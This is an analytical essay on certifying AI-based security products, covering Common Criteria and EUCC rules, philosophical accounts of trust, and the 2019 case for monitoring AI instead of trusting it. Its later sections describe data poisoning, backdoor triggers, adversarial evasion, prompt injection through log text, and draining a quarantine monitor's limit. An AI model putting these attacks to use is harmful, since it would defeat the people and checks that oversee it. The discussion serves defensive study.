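# Trust versus reliability in certifying AI systems for cybersecurity

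## What a security certificate covers and where AI enters it

A security certificate is a formal statement by a third party that a computer product has passed a check against stated security requirements. Government agencies and companies ask for such certificates when they buy firewalls, smartcards or operating systems, since few of them could examine the product themselves. Certification developed for products whose behaviour programmers write out in code. Many security products now also contain an AI component, a part that learned its behaviour from data, and people disagree about what a certificate for such a product should achieve. In 2019 Mariarosaria Taddeo, Tom McCutcheon and Luciano Floridi argued that it should require continuous monitoring and control rather than aim at trust, by which they meant delegating a task with little or no control over its execution. Whether they are right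 depends partly on what existing certificates already do.

### How a Common Criteria evaluation works

Common Criteria is the best-known international scheme for certifying whole products. Six governments (Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, the UK and the US) created it in the 1990s by merging older standards, and it is now the ISO/IEC 15408 series. It contains a catalogue of security functions, such as access control or event logging, and a catalogue of ways to gain confidence in them, such as functional testing or a search for vulnerabilities. The vendor picks from both catalogues, and the standard does not prescribe what a firewall or a database must do.

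The vendor records its choices in a document called the Security Target. It identifies the product, or part of a product, that a testing laboratory will examine, lists the security functions the vendor claims for it, and states assumptions about where and how customers will use it. Vendors often start from a Protection Profile, a template for one type of product. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) describes the usual sequence. The vendor produces evidence that the product meets the Security Target and gives both documents to the laboratory. The laboratory checks the evidence against the Security Target, then does its own testing and vulnerability analysis. A certification body reviews the laboratory's findings and issues the certificate.

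Each certificate carries an assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7, which records how thoroughly the laboratory checked the vendor's claims. Matyas and Svenda (2026), in *sec-certs*, describe the seven levels as a hierarchy in which each level brings new or more demanding components. A higher level does not mean that the vendor claimed more. According to Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023), in *sec-certs*, the certification process takes months or even years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

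FIPS 140, a US government standard, applies more narrowly, to a cryptographic module, meaning the hardware, software or firmware that does the encryption. The standard, not the vendor, sets the requirements, and it has four security levels. Matyas and Svenda count more than 5,000 FIPS 140 certificates, of which between 950 and 1,000 were active in March 2026. In an interview with Zorz (2026), *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it*, Mariia Bakhtina, a research specialist at Masaryk University in Brno, explained that a certificate covers the module within its defined boundary and not the application around it. An intrusion detector might well use a validated module to encrypt its alerts, but the alerts could still be wrong.

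### What lies outside the certificate

Bakhtina said that, for Common Criteria, "certified" means that the product "meets the criteria the vendor claimed, within the scope that was defined". ISO/IEC advise purchasers, in a draft of the standard, to consider which properties the laboratory evaluated, and by what methods, before deciding whether the result is useful to them.

The scope of a certificate can be narrow. Janovsky and colleagues cite a certified network camera that was evaluated on the assumption that nobody could connect a malicious device to the local network, so the laboratory probably never tested the camera's network interface. In sec-certs' *Comparing certificates*, the entry for a Cisco firewall lists clustering (joining several firewalls into one) as untested and out of scope, and several services as disabled in the evaluated configuration.

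A certificate also has a date, and in the same interview Bakhtina said that roughly 6 in 10 of the vulnerabilities her team matched to certified products, excluding smartcards, became public after it. The figure comes from the paper by Janovsky and colleagues, who collected the records of 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates from the official Common Criteria portal and converted the accompanying PDF documents into text. A program then searched for each product in the US National Vulnerability Database and accepted a match only if the vendor was identical, the version numbers agreed and the product name was similar enough to the title on the certificate. Two of the researchers checked the matches for 100 randomly chosen certificates by hand and found that 89% of the matches were correct.

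The program found at least one vulnerability for 362 certified products. About 41% of the vulnerabilities became public before the certification date and 59% after it. The analysis excludes smartcards because that industry seldom reports its flaws through the database.

This is good evidence that a certificate ages, but it supports less than the 59% figure might suggest. That figure is a share of the vulnerabilities the program could match, not of certified products. The database is incomplete, so the true number of vulnerabilities is probably higher. But the matching ignores the boundary of the evaluation, so some of the flaws will be in parts that no laboratory was asked to examine. The 41% is in some ways harder to explain, because it is often unclear from the public documents whether the vendor patched those flaws before the evaluation, or the laboratory ruled them out of scope or missed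 them.

Stricter evaluation seems to help a little. In the same data, the assurance level had a moderate negative correlation with the average severity of vulnerabilities (−0.28) but almost no correlation with their number (−0.02). The data cover very different kinds of product, so product type may explain part of the effect.

Certified products also contain other certified products, so a flaw in one can affect those that contain it. In 2017 researchers described ROCA, a weakness in how certain Infineon chips generated encryption keys. Janovsky and colleagues linked 16 certificates directly to the flaw and found another 119 that referred to those 16. Estonia had issued identity cards with such a chip. An Austrian incident memo went to all EU member states in June 2017, but it named other products, and the Estonian government did not learn that its cards were affected until September.

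### Patches and changed versions

A certificate for one version conflicts with the ordinary security practice of installing patches. In a well-known case, Windows 2000 was certified in 2002 at level EAL4 with Service Pack 3 and one patch, according to teaching slides from Masaryk University. An administrator who installed the next patch was, strictly speaking, no longer running the certified version.

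Common Criteria deals with this through a procedure called assurance continuity. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Assurance Continuity* (2025) describes two forms, maintenance and re-evaluation, that extend a certificate to an updated version without an entirely new certification. For maintenance, the developer writes an impact analysis report that describes the changes and argues that they do not weaken the assurance. If the certification body agrees, it adds the new version to a list attached to the certificate, and a public maintenance report describes the changes. For larger changes, the laboratory re-evaluates the product and can reuse earlier results that still hold.

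The weak point is that the developer makes the argument out of public view. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 maintenance updates for products found to have vulnerabilities after certification. One update fixed three flaws that were already public when the product was certified three years earlier. Another left a vulnerable feature in place and changed the user guidance to keep it disabled. In several, vulnerabilities were dismissed as out of scope, and the reasons were given only in the unpublished impact analysis.

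The European Union has written the procedure into law. Its Common Criteria scheme, the EUCC, has applied since 27 February 2025 under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024). Certificates last up to five years, or longer if the national authority approves. The holder must ensure that the products it sells under the certificate are "strictly identical" to the certified one. If it changes the product and wants to keep the certificate, it submits an impact analysis, and the certification body classifies the change as minor or major.

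The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) defined minor and major changes. A minor change does not adversely affect the assurance that the certificate expresses, while a major change may do so and requires re-evaluation. The Commission gives resolving an exploitable vulnerability as an example of a major change, so the patches that customers need most urgently also require re-evaluation.

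To soften this, a vendor can have its patching procedure evaluated along with the product. What it may do afterwards depends on the patch:

- If the patch affects only functions outside the evaluated part, the vendor reports it to the certification body and the certificate stays as it is.
- If it makes a minor change that the vendor specified in advance, the laboratory reviews it and the certification body updates the certificate.
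- If it repairs a confirmed vulnerability with critical effects, the vendor may release it while the laboratory is still re-evaluating the product.

In each case the vendor has five working days to report or submit the patch.

The EUCC therefore covers more than a product's security at the time of certification. The European Commission requires certificate holders to follow reports of vulnerabilities in their products and analyse the impact of each one. National authorities must sample at least 4% of certificates every year. If a flaw is serious and no remedy exists, the certification body withdraws the certificate. Arguments for including monitoring in certification need to account for these existing requirements. However, this monitoring gathers information about a product model and the threats to it. It does not track what an installed copy does on a particular customer's network, where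 many of an AI component's problems would appear.

### Two roles for AI, and one example

AI has two roles in cybersecurity. It can perform a security task, such as finding intruders or sorting alerts, and then the buyer wants to know whether it performs the task well. It can also need securing itself, because an attacker may try to deceive, corrupt or steal it. A translation program has only the second role, but a security product with an AI component has both, and the two roles interact.

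One example is a network intrusion detector that uses machine learning. It receives a summary of every connection on an organisation's network, including the computers involved, the time, the duration, the amount of data sent and the packet sizes. It uses these summaries to score how closely each computer's recent traffic resembles an attack. If the score passes one threshold, the detector alerts a human analyst. If it passes a higher threshold, the detector can quarantine the computer by instructing the network equipment to block all of its connections except one for maintenance. The customer chooses whether quarantine happens automatically or requires an analyst's approval, and an analyst can lift it at any time. The detector cannot delete files or change anything else. Every month the vendor retrains the model on recent traffic, including traffic from customers who agree to share it, and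 sends out the new version.

The detector can miss an intruder, or it can cut off a computer that people need, such as a hospital server that delivers laboratory results. Its power to quarantine also makes it worth attacking. An intruder who can make a healthy server's traffic look infected can get the defender's own detector to take the server offline.

A vendor could seek a Common Criteria certificate for such a product today. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Common Criteria Quick Reference Card* (2018) lists "profile based anomaly detection" and automatic responses to a suspected violation among the functions in the scheme's catalogue. Related products have already been certified. In July 2021, for example, the US scheme certified a VMware sensor for detecting attacks on individual Windows computers as application software, according to sec-certs. The category alone does not show whether the laboratory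 tested how well the sensor detects attacks, so a buyer would have to read the Security Target to find out.

### How a learned model differs, and how it can go wrong

When a programmer writes detection code, an evaluator can read its rules, for instance that twenty failed logins in a minute trigger an alarm. A learned model instead consists of numerical weights, often millions, that a training procedure adjusted until the model's output fitted the examples. No single weight corresponds to a rule that anyone could look up or correct.

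This gives attackers some additional openings. An adversarial input is one an attacker has shaped so that the model misjudges it. For example, an intruder might copy files out in small pieces at irregular intervals to keep the detector's score under the threshold. Data poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker gets malicious examples into the training data. Somebody with a foothold on a customer's network could send a little suspicious traffic every day until the model, which is retrained monthly, classifies it as normal.

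A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. For example, the detector might score any connection as harmless if its packets follow one odd sequence of sizes. Someone can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data or by altering the model file. Ordinary testing is unlikely to include the trigger.

In prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in the data given to a language model, and the model follows it. This works because the model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text. The detector described here processes only connection records, so it is not exposed to this attack. A vendor who added a language-model assistant to read log entries and summarise alerts would introduce the problem, since an attacker can often write text into a log, for example by choosing a file name.

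Drift is change over time in a system's inputs or behaviour relative to what the laboratory tested, and it can happen without an attacker. Suppose large transfers at night used to be a fair sign of theft. If a customer moves its backups to a cloud provider, such transfers become routine, and the detector starts to quarantine healthy machines. Intruders also change their methods, and the detector then misses more intrusions.

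The rules on patches don't fit retraining well. Each monthly retraining changes the product and can shift any of the model's scores, so a vendor would find it hard to show that the change is minor under the EUCC's definition. The vendor might try to have retraining accepted in advance as a predetermined minor change, but it would then be vouching for weights that do not exist yet. If it stopped retraining instead, the detector would remain strictly identical to the certified version, as the regulation requires, but would get worse as the network around it changed.

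## What trust means in philosophy and in security engineering

People who write about systems like the intrusion detector use "trust" in four different senses, and a system can count as trusted in one sense but not in another. Because the detector changes every month, one could say that its buyer will have to trust it, or that nobody should trust it. These two claims may not conflict, since they may use "trust" in different senses.

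### Trust as delegation without control

*Modelling trust in artificial agents* (Taddeo, 2010) defines trust for software agents that trade with each other. Taddeo writes buyer A's purchase of good g from seller B as P(A, B, g), and trust as T(P(A, B, g)). Trust is therefore a property of the purchase, a way of carrying it out, and not a separate relation between the two agents. A relation T(A, B) would mean that the buyer trusts the seller with everything, but someone who trusts a seller on eBay does not necessarily trust the same person as a lawyer.

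A purchase involves trust when the buyer saves effort by leaving part of the work to the seller without supervising how the seller does it. As Taddeo writes in *Trusting Digital Technologies Correctly* (2017), "Delegation without supervision characterises the presence of trust". In her example, Bob hears from Alice that the grocery store is closed and starts looking for another shop without walking over to check.

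A software agent needs grounds for trusting a seller. It calculates what fraction of the seller's past actions of the same kind succeeded and compares the result with a threshold. Taddeo calls this measure trustworthiness, and the agent uses it to estimate how likely it is to gain from the deal and how much it risks. The agent can still buy from a seller with no record, but the purchase isn't based on trust. Taddeo loosens the requirement for human beings, so a man who picks a bank at random because he doesn't want to think about his bills also trusts the bank.

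Trust in this sense has degrees. Let x be the share of its resources (time and energy) that an agent uses to reach its goal, including any supervision, on a scale from 0 to 1. The level of trust y is then

y = (1 − 2x)³

An agent that spends none of its resources on supervising or replacing the other has a trust level of 1. The level falls to about 0.51 if it spends a tenth of its resources, 0.125 if it spends a quarter, and 0 if it spends half (x = 0.5). If it spends everything (x = 1), the level is −1, which is complete distrust. The exponent represents how friendly the environment is, and other odd numbers would also work.

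The equation is a modelling choice that isn't based on measurements, so its exact values mean little and their sign matters more. Trust stays positive for any x below one half, so light supervision in the 2010 model reduces trust without eliminating it, whereas the sentence from 2017 seems to treat trust and supervision as strictly incompatible. The 2019 paper, with its "little or no control", falls between the two.

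In this vocabulary, "reliance" means delegating a task while keeping some control over it. *On the Risks of Trusting Artificial Intelligence* (2021) uses the word this way when it discusses how people could rely on AI for cybersecurity where trusting it is not justified but using it would still be beneficial. Most philosophers use "reliance" more broadly.

### Trust that someone can betray

The philosopher Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) treats relying on something as counting on it, whether or not one controls it. Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits to tell the time. If he had slept in one day, he might have disappointed them, but he would not have betrayed them, because they were not depending on his good will.

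Baier defines trust as reliance on another's good will. She imagines a local shop where somebody has poisoned the food. Customers with nowhere else to go may keep buying there and count on new security guards to frighten off poisoners. They then rely on other people's fear instead of their good will.

Baier analyses trust as a three-part relation in which A trusts B with some valued thing C, and B has some discretion over how to look after it. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple exceeds the discretion the parents gave her, even if she means well. Discretion also makes trust risky, because a plumber can pass off bad work as an honest judgement, and the customer may not notice the harm. Baier says people can also trust firms and nations, which leaves room for trust in an AI vendor.

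Later philosophers mostly kept the distinction but disagreed about what must be added to reliance to make it trust. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, call this the "extra factor". Karen Jones identified it as an expectation that the trusted person will be moved by the thought that someone is counting on her. Katherine Hawley argued instead that trusting people means relying on them to do what they have committed to do.

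One advantage of Hawley's approach is that it separates distrust from a lack of trust. Distrust implies moral criticism, for instance of a friend who has given away a secret. Most people neither trust nor distrust their doctor to repair their car, since the doctor never committed to doing so. Similarly, a customer could neither trust nor distrust the detector, which has made no commitments, and still distrust a vendor that broke its commitments.

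### Trust as an attitude to calibrate

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, are less interested in betrayal. In a widely used 2004 review of trust in automation, John Lee and Katrina See defined trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. This attitude influences whether people rely on the machine, but so do workload and other pressures.

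Lee and See judge trust by its calibration, meaning how well it matches the machine's actual capability. Suppose nine out of ten of the detector's quarantines are correct. An analyst who never questions a quarantine trusts the detector too much and will leave healthy machines cut off, while one who dismisses most of its alerts trusts it too little and will miss intruders. Trust should also be specific to each task, since the detector might be excellent at flagging a computer that scans the whole network but poor at flagging slow data theft.

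Trust in Lee and See's sense can easily differ from trust in Taddeo's. A hospital with no analyst on the night shift may leave automatic quarantine switched on even though its staff think poorly of the detector. The staff trust the detector in Taddeo's sense because they have delegated quarantine decisions to it without control, but they hardly trust it in Lee and See's sense.

### Trusted and trustworthy in computer security

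Security engineers call a component trusted if its failure can break the security policy, the rules about who may do what in a system. The label describes the component's position, not its quality. A program that checks passwords is trusted if a flaw in it would let an intruder in, even if a careless beginner wrote it. A component is trustworthy if it deserves to be relied on in that position.

A system's trusted computing base is all the hardware, firmware and software on which its security policy depends. Anything outside the base should be able to misbehave without breaking the policy. The Orange Book, a set of evaluation criteria issued by the US Department of Defense in the 1980s, graded systems mainly by how their makers had built this base.

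Engineers try to keep the trusted computing base small, because somebody has to examine all of it. In 2009 researchers at NICTA, an Australian institute, published a mathematical proof that the code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, matches its specification. A kernel is trusted whether or not anyone has verified it, but the proof gave people grounds for thinking seL4 trustworthy too, provided that the proof's assumptions hold. The Infineon chips in Estonia's identity cards remained trusted after researchers described the ROCA weakness, even though people then knew that the chips were not trustworthy.

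Engineers therefore want fewer trusted components. They also have to specify the policy, because the same component can be trusted under one policy and not under another. If a hospital's policy is that the server with its laboratory results must stay reachable, a detector that can quarantine that server is trusted. A detector that only sends alerts is not, because it cannot break that policy. The alert-only detector would be trusted under a policy that infected computers must come off the network within an hour, if nothing else on the network can find them.

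### Ryan's argument that AI can be relied on but not trusted

The moral sense of trust has caused the most argument over AI. In its 2019 guidelines for "trustworthy AI", the European Commission's expert group on AI treated the technology itself, and not only the people behind it, as something to trust. Ryan (2020) argued in *In AI We Trust* that this is a mistake.

Ryan gathers five components of trust from the philosophical literature: A is confident that B will do something, believes that B is competent to do it, is vulnerable if B does not, might feel betrayed by B, and has some view of B's motive. He accepts that AI can satisfy the conditions on confidence, competence and vulnerability, but objects that it cannot satisfy those on betrayal and motive. Accounts like those of Baier and Jones require good will, and an AI system feels nothing towards its users. Other accounts require that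 B has a duty and can take the blame for neglecting it, and Ryan holds that AI cannot.

Another account, the "rational" one, holds that trusting B just means predicting from past performance that B will do the task. AI easily meets this definition, but Ryan denies that it describes trust at all. He borrows an example from Nancy Potter, in which an employer treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can predict his behaviour and rely on it, but it would be odd to say that they trust him. Ryan also notes, following Onora O'Neill, that people can trust someone more than that person's record supports, as when they make peace with those who broke earlier agreements.

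He also worries that treating the AI system as the trustworthy party can make it easier for its developers and operators to escape responsibility when it does harm. He would replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI", meaning AI that people can depend on, not AI with a measured failure rate. *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines* likewise treats an entity as morally trustworthy only if it really has the qualities, such as responsibility, that the trusting person sees in it.

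Ryan's rejection of the rational account is the step most open to question. His examples show that people mean more than prediction when they speak of trusting each other, but they do not show that a technical definition made for agents without feelings, such as Taddeo's, is confused. Ryan and Taddeo give similar advice for almost opposite reasons. Ryan thinks AI is not the kind of thing anyone could properly trust, while Taddeo thinks people trust it all the time and that this is the danger.

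### Replies to Ryan and other sceptics

Some philosophers argue that AI has enough agency to be trusted. Durán and Pozzi describe an argument by Starke and colleagues that starts from the Berlin key, which a person can remove from the lock only after locking the door. The key helps make people lock up, so it acts in a minimal sense, and by the same reasoning so would an AI system. Durán and Pozzi doubt that this minimal agency can support the moral expectations that come with trust. The example seems weak on that point, since nobody would hold the key responsible for a burglary.

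Ferrario and colleagues leave out the moral element. They say a person has "simple trust" in a system when they rely on it without still checking whether they should. A doctor might compare an AI system's treatment recommendations with her own judgement for some months, find them good and stop comparing. She then has simple trust in it. If she also believes it is trustworthy, she has what they call "paradigmatic trust". Their account is close to Taddeo's, and Ryan would presumably classify what they describe as reliance.

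Nickel, like Baier, emphasises discretion. A doctor who lets an AI system estimate which patients will need intensive care after surgery gives it some authority over that question. She expects the system to work as it should, but its developers are obliged to make it do so, so she trusts them through the system. Sutrop's view is simpler: all trust in AI is really trust in the people and institutions behind it. Durán and Pozzi say that Nickel's position may amount to the same thing. Their objection to both views is that developers cannot always foresee what a learning system will do.

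Ryan accepts that people can trust organisations. He says that people who use eBay rely on the website and its algorithms but trust the company, and the same distinction fits the detector quite well. A hospital can trust the vendor to test each month's model before sending it out. If the vendor skipped the tests to save money, it would betray the hospital. If it tested honestly and the model still quarantined a healthy server, the hospital would be disappointed and might have a claim for damages, but nobody would have betrayed it. The objection about foresight therefore limits what a customer can reasonably trust a vendor to do, but it does not rule out trusting the vendor.

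### Four cases

The senses are easier to tell apart on examples that strain them:

- A technician climbs a ladder in a server room.
- A company audits the actions of a system administrator every month.
- An official signs documents with a certified smartcard that holds a secret key.
- The detector quarantines computers automatically, either alone or with a monitor.

The monitor here is a small separate program that blocks any quarantine of certain critical servers and suspends automatic quarantine after, say, five in an hour.

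| Case | Delegation with little or no control? | Could it betray anyone? | Is there an attitude to calibrate? | Could its failure break the security policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder | Only in a stretched sense | No | Yes | No |
| Audited administrator | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Certified smartcard | Yes, during use | No, but its maker could | Yes | Yes |
| Detector alone | Yes | No, but its vendor could | Yes | Yes |
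| Detector with monitor | Less so | No, but its vendor could | Yes, towards both programs | Yes, mainly by missing intruders |

The ladder fits Taddeo's definition poorly because it performs no task of its own, although the technician does not supervise it. Its collapse would injure someone, not break a rule about access to data. Lee and See wrote about automation, but the idea of calibration also applies to a ladder, since the technician can overestimate or underestimate its strength. The calibration column has a "yes" in every row because people can misjudge anything they depend on. Calibration is therefore useful for assessing users but does not help in deciding which systems to call trusted.

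The administrator's case makes it hard to maintain that checking someone rules out trusting them. Her passwords open every machine, so she is trusted in the engineering sense whatever the audit finds. If she sold customer data, her employer would rightly feel as betrayed as if it had never audited her. But the audit gives the employer some control, so in Taddeo's sense it trusts her less than it would without the audit.

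A laboratory examined the smartcard's design before use. The official cannot see what happens inside the card when it produces a signature. Certification gave the official a reason to delegate, but no control over the result.

The detector without a monitor looks like a clear case of trust in Taddeo's sense, but an analyst can still lift any quarantine. Whether that power counts as control depends on whether anyone is watching. Under the 2010 equation, an unused power does not reduce trust, so trust remains at its maximum. If reliance is defined to include the mere power to stop a system, the same arrangement counts as reliance. For security purposes, it seems better to consider whether somebody would notice a wrongful quarantine in time to act.

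With the monitor in place, the detector can no longer take the critical servers offline, so the monitor replaces the detector in the trusted computing base for the availability of those servers. The monitor does nothing about intruders that the detector misses, so the hospital depends on the detector to catch intruders as much as before.

### Does monitoring exclude trust?

Taddeo defines trust in a way that excludes close monitoring. This is sensible because trust benefits a society by freeing people from checking on one another. Taddeo imagines a society without trust in doctors, teachers or drivers, where people would have to spend much of their time watching others work and would neglect their own tasks. An employer who reads everything an administrator types gets the administrator's work but loses this benefit. Ferrario and colleagues similarly say that trust reduces the need for monitoring.

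On Baier's account, trusting someone means giving them discretion, and someone who needs approval for every step has none. In later work she described trusting as a willingness not to control and monitor the person trusted. *Baier's Hume* adds that, in her view, a theory cannot build trust out of controls that people impose to limit the damage from a betrayal. Someone who depends only on such controls is in the same position as the shop's customers who count on the guards.

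A lack of monitoring cannot be what turns reliance into trust. Durán and Pozzi object to Ferrario and colleagues by asking why reliance should need constant monitoring when trust does not. People rely on lamps and ladders for years without checking them. Not every definition of trust requires the absence of supervision, either. *The case for e-trust* says that trust is usually understood as a decision to depend on another agent's foreseeable behaviour, and people can depend on behaviour they also observe.

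Monitoring is also seldom complete. An audit may show which files the administrator opened but not what she remembered or told a friend, so the company has to trust her about the rest. In the essays that *Baier's Hume* discusses, Baier lists both constant checking and refusing to check at all for fear of giving offence among the ways trust goes wrong. That leaves room for trusting someone while verifying some of what they do.

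Taddeo's own measure of trustworthiness is the fraction of past actions that succeeded, so someone must have recorded the successes and failures. A buyer can leave a seller unsupervised and still check whether the goods arrived. If no one checked, the fraction would stay the same while the seller got worse. Taddeo calls a similar danger "trust and forget", in which people stop noticing a technology until something goes badly wrong. Her example is COMPAS, software that US courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, the software had wrongly rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Taddeo calls for meaningful human oversight of such software, but not supervision of every run, which would defeat its purpose.

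It therefore seems too strong to say that monitoring excludes trust in general. Monitoring reduces trust in Taddeo's sense, since part of what she means by trust is a lack of monitoring. It can crowd out trust in the moral sense, but only if it leaves the other person little discretion or shows that nobody expects good will from them. The risk of hurting people's feelings is a good reason not to check on them, but a machine has no feelings, so the remaining reason not to check on the detector is the effort it takes.

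When one person supervises another, more control usually takes more time, but a machine can provide a lot of control with little effort. An automatic monitor might use 2% of the resources that a hospital devotes to intrusion detection and still be able to block any quarantine. If x is 0.02, Taddeo's equation gives a trust level of about 0.88, close to the maximum, although the hospital has kept a good deal of control. The equation measures the effort of supervising and the 2019 definition concerns control, so they classify this case differently. For a certificate, control is more useful to assess, because whether a monitor works matters more than how many resources it uses.

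The definition of trust affects how to judge the 2019 paper's proposal that certificates require monitoring instead of aiming at trust. If trust means delegation without control, requiring monitoring is nearly the same as not aiming at trust, and people can only disagree about how much control is worthwhile. If trust is meant in Lee and See's sense, a certificate could reasonably aim at the right amount of trust, and monitoring would supply the evidence. Simply warning analysts not to trust the detector might then even do harm, if they responded by ignoring good alerts.

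In the moral sense of trust, the certificate concerns the vendor, who makes commitments such as reporting a patch within five working days and can betray customers by breaking them. A security engineer would ask which components can break the policy once the monitor is in place. The monitor is one of them, because an attacker can remove its protection by switching it off or by using up its limit of five quarantines before the real attack.

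## The argument that AI security tools should not be trusted

*Trusting artificial intelligence in cybersecurity is a double-edged sword*, by Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2019. Taddeo and Floridi worked at the Oxford Internet Institute, and McCutcheon at the British government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The three expected AI to help defenders test and repair software, detect intruders and respond to attacks. They wanted defenders to use it, and objected only to using it without control.

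### The steps of the argument

The authors do not number their premises, but the argument has seven steps:

1. Delegating a task without control is justified only if people can assess the system's trustworthiness and find it high enough. As in Taddeo's 2010 model, this assessment rests on past behaviour.
2. An AI component's past behaviour does not predict how it will behave under future attacks.
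3. Its past behaviour does not rule out an existing compromise either, such as a backdoor that nobody has triggered yet.
4. Therefore people cannot properly assess the trustworthiness of AI components that perform security tasks, and trust in them is unwarranted.
5. Delegating these tasks can still be worthwhile if people keep enough control to limit the risk.
6. Standards that seek to elicit trust neglect this control.
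7. Therefore standards should aim at reliability instead.

In this argument, "reliability" means that the technology can do the job, but that the risk of unexpected behaviour is too high to leave it without control. Engineers normally use the word for a measured rate of failure.

Suppose the intrusion detector has run at a hospital for a year without a wrongful quarantine. That record mostly reflects ordinary traffic. An attacker who wants to take a server offline will look for traffic unlike anything in the record, so the record is weak evidence about how the detector would handle such traffic (step 2). It is even weaker evidence about a backdoor (step 3), since the record would look the same with or without one until somebody sent the trigger. If the hospital thought at the start of the year that there was a 1% chance of a backdoor, it should still put the chance at about 1% at the end.

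Step 2 is too strong, because a detector that has withstood many skilled attackers will probably withstand similar attacks in future. The argument only needs the weaker claim that past behaviour cannot give people enough confidence about new attacks. It also needs a reason why testing before deployment cannot provide the missing confidence, and the reason offered is that nobody can try every possible disturbance of the input.

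Step 1 has an exception. If the worst possible failure would do less harm than the system does good, delegation is worthwhile however likely failure is. For example, a hospital might let the detector decide only the order in which analysts read their alerts. If the analysts read all of them promptly, it hardly matters that nobody can assess the detector's trustworthiness.

The conclusion in step 4 is also provisional. Taddeo and colleagues write that trust is unwarranted "as long as the assessment of trustworthiness remains problematic", so better assessment methods could in principle make trust warranted.

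### The evidence the authors used in 2019

The examples in the article come from experiments published between 2016 and 2018. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) covers data poisoning in linear regression, a simple method for predicting a number. One dataset included 5,700 patients who took the blood thinner warfarin, and the models predicted each patient's dose from information such as genes and other medicines. The researchers took a sample of the records and added false ones designed to do as much damage as possible. When the false records made up 8% of the training data, the predicted dose changed by 75.06% for half of the patients. At 20%, it changed by 139.31% for half of them in one type of model.

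Taddeo and colleagues describe the patients as "relying on the system for their treatment", but the experiment used existing records and nobody received the wrong doses. They also omit the defence that Jagielski and colleagues proposed in the same paper, which repeatedly fits a model to the data, each time setting aside the records that fit worst, until the result settles. In most of their experiments, the defended model's error was within 1% of that of a model trained on clean data. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) tested warfarin dosing again and found that even 2% of poisoned data harmed the predictions, but that a newer defence significantly reduced the number of patients with an unacceptable dose. The dosage study is therefore good evidence that a little poisoned data can do serious harm, but not that defenders are unable to prevent it.

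The other examples come from image recognition. Researchers 3D-printed a turtle that a model classified as a rifle, used a sticker to make a model mistake stop signs for speed limit signs, and fooled a face recognition system with specially made glasses. None of these systems was a security tool, although the authors suggest that the glasses might also fool a system that controls entry to a building. They could have cited more relevant evidence from the introduction to the warfarin paper, where Jagielski and colleagues list earlier poisoning attacks on spam filters, on detectors of denial-of-service attacks (which flood a service with traffic) and on programs that recognise malicious PDF files.

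These experiments show what an attacker can achieve, but not how often attackers try. Step 4 requires only that customers cannot rule such attacks out, so it does not depend on their frequency. But someone deciding how much to spend on control needs at least a rough estimate of that frequency.

### What the authors would require

Taddeo and colleagues propose three requirements for standards and certificates:

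- **In-house development.** Reliable suppliers should design and develop their models themselves. They should also collect, check and securely store the data for training and testing.
- **Adversarial training.** Developers should train the model against another AI system that attacks it, and standards should specify how sophisticated the attacks must be.
- **Constant monitoring.** The provider should watch the deployed system around the clock, comparing it with a copy kept under controlled conditions, and respond when the two diverge.

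The authors would apply all three in full to national security, defence and critical infrastructure. They accept that the cost may be too high for ordinary commercial products, so smaller firms might adopt only some of them. The authors count hospitals as critical infrastructure, so the hospital with the intrusion detector would have to meet all three.

Only monitoring gives anyone control over how the detector does its work, and only if somebody can act on an alarm in time. In-house development and adversarial training take place before deployment and make the detector more likely to behave as expected, which in the authors' own terms makes it more trustworthy. The article's practical advice is therefore less opposed to building trustworthy systems than its argument suggests.

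### In-house development when vendors depend on others

The case for in-house development is that outside services give attackers more ways in. An attacker who breaks into a cloud service that a vendor uses for training may be able to reach both the model and its data. Taddeo and colleagues claim only that working in house would prevent many of the attacks that depend on internet access to models and data.

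The requirement is harder to meet today because vendors often build on models that other companies trained. The detector's vendor might, for example, rent a language model to summarise alerts. The authors list commercial language-processing services among those that make attacks easier, so a rented model would break their rule. Few security vendors could afford to train a large language model. If the rule were strict, most would have to leave out the summarising feature, which a power station might accept more readily than a small business.

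Outside data creates a similar difficulty. To recognise new threats, detection tools often learn from shared sources such as VirusTotal, an online platform for information about malicious files. As Jagielski and colleagues point out, attackers can submit entries there too. Attackers can also plant misleading data in the customer traffic used to retrain the detector. A vendor that used only data from its own laboratory would be less exposed to poisoning, but its detector would take longer to learn about new kinds of attack.

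"In house" also covers work done at the supplier. The hospital still sees neither the training data nor the people who handle it, and it has to judge which suppliers are "reliable". The requirement depends on that judgement, but the article does not explain how to make it.

A looser version would be more practical for most products. The vendor could record where every model and dataset came from, and keep a fixed copy of any outside model so that its supplier cannot change it unnoticed. It could also prevent outside components from ordering a quarantine. These measures would limit what an attacker could do with a backdoor already in the model, but they would not remove the backdoor.

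### Does the argument prove too much?

If steps 2 and 3 undermine trust in the detector, they seem to undermine trust in almost everything else, including the employees and software that organisations depend on. A system administrator's ten years of honest work do not show how she would react to a large bribe, and a spy behaves like a loyal employee until she receives orders. Customers can seldom read the source code of the software they buy, and researchers keep finding flaws in certified products.

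Taddeo and colleagues could accept much of this. Organisations keep some control over administrators, through audits or by requiring two people to approve dangerous changes, and they monitor ordinary software, so it is not absurd for an argument to recommend control in these cases too.

It is harder to explain why AI should need special treatment. The detector does differ from the administrator, who can explain her reasons and knows that she could go to prison. Bribing her compromises one hospital, whereas traffic that deceives the detector may work against every customer with the same version. Ordinary software also has the same flaws at every customer, but somebody with the source code can find and correct the faulty lines, which is not possible with a learned model because it has no such lines.

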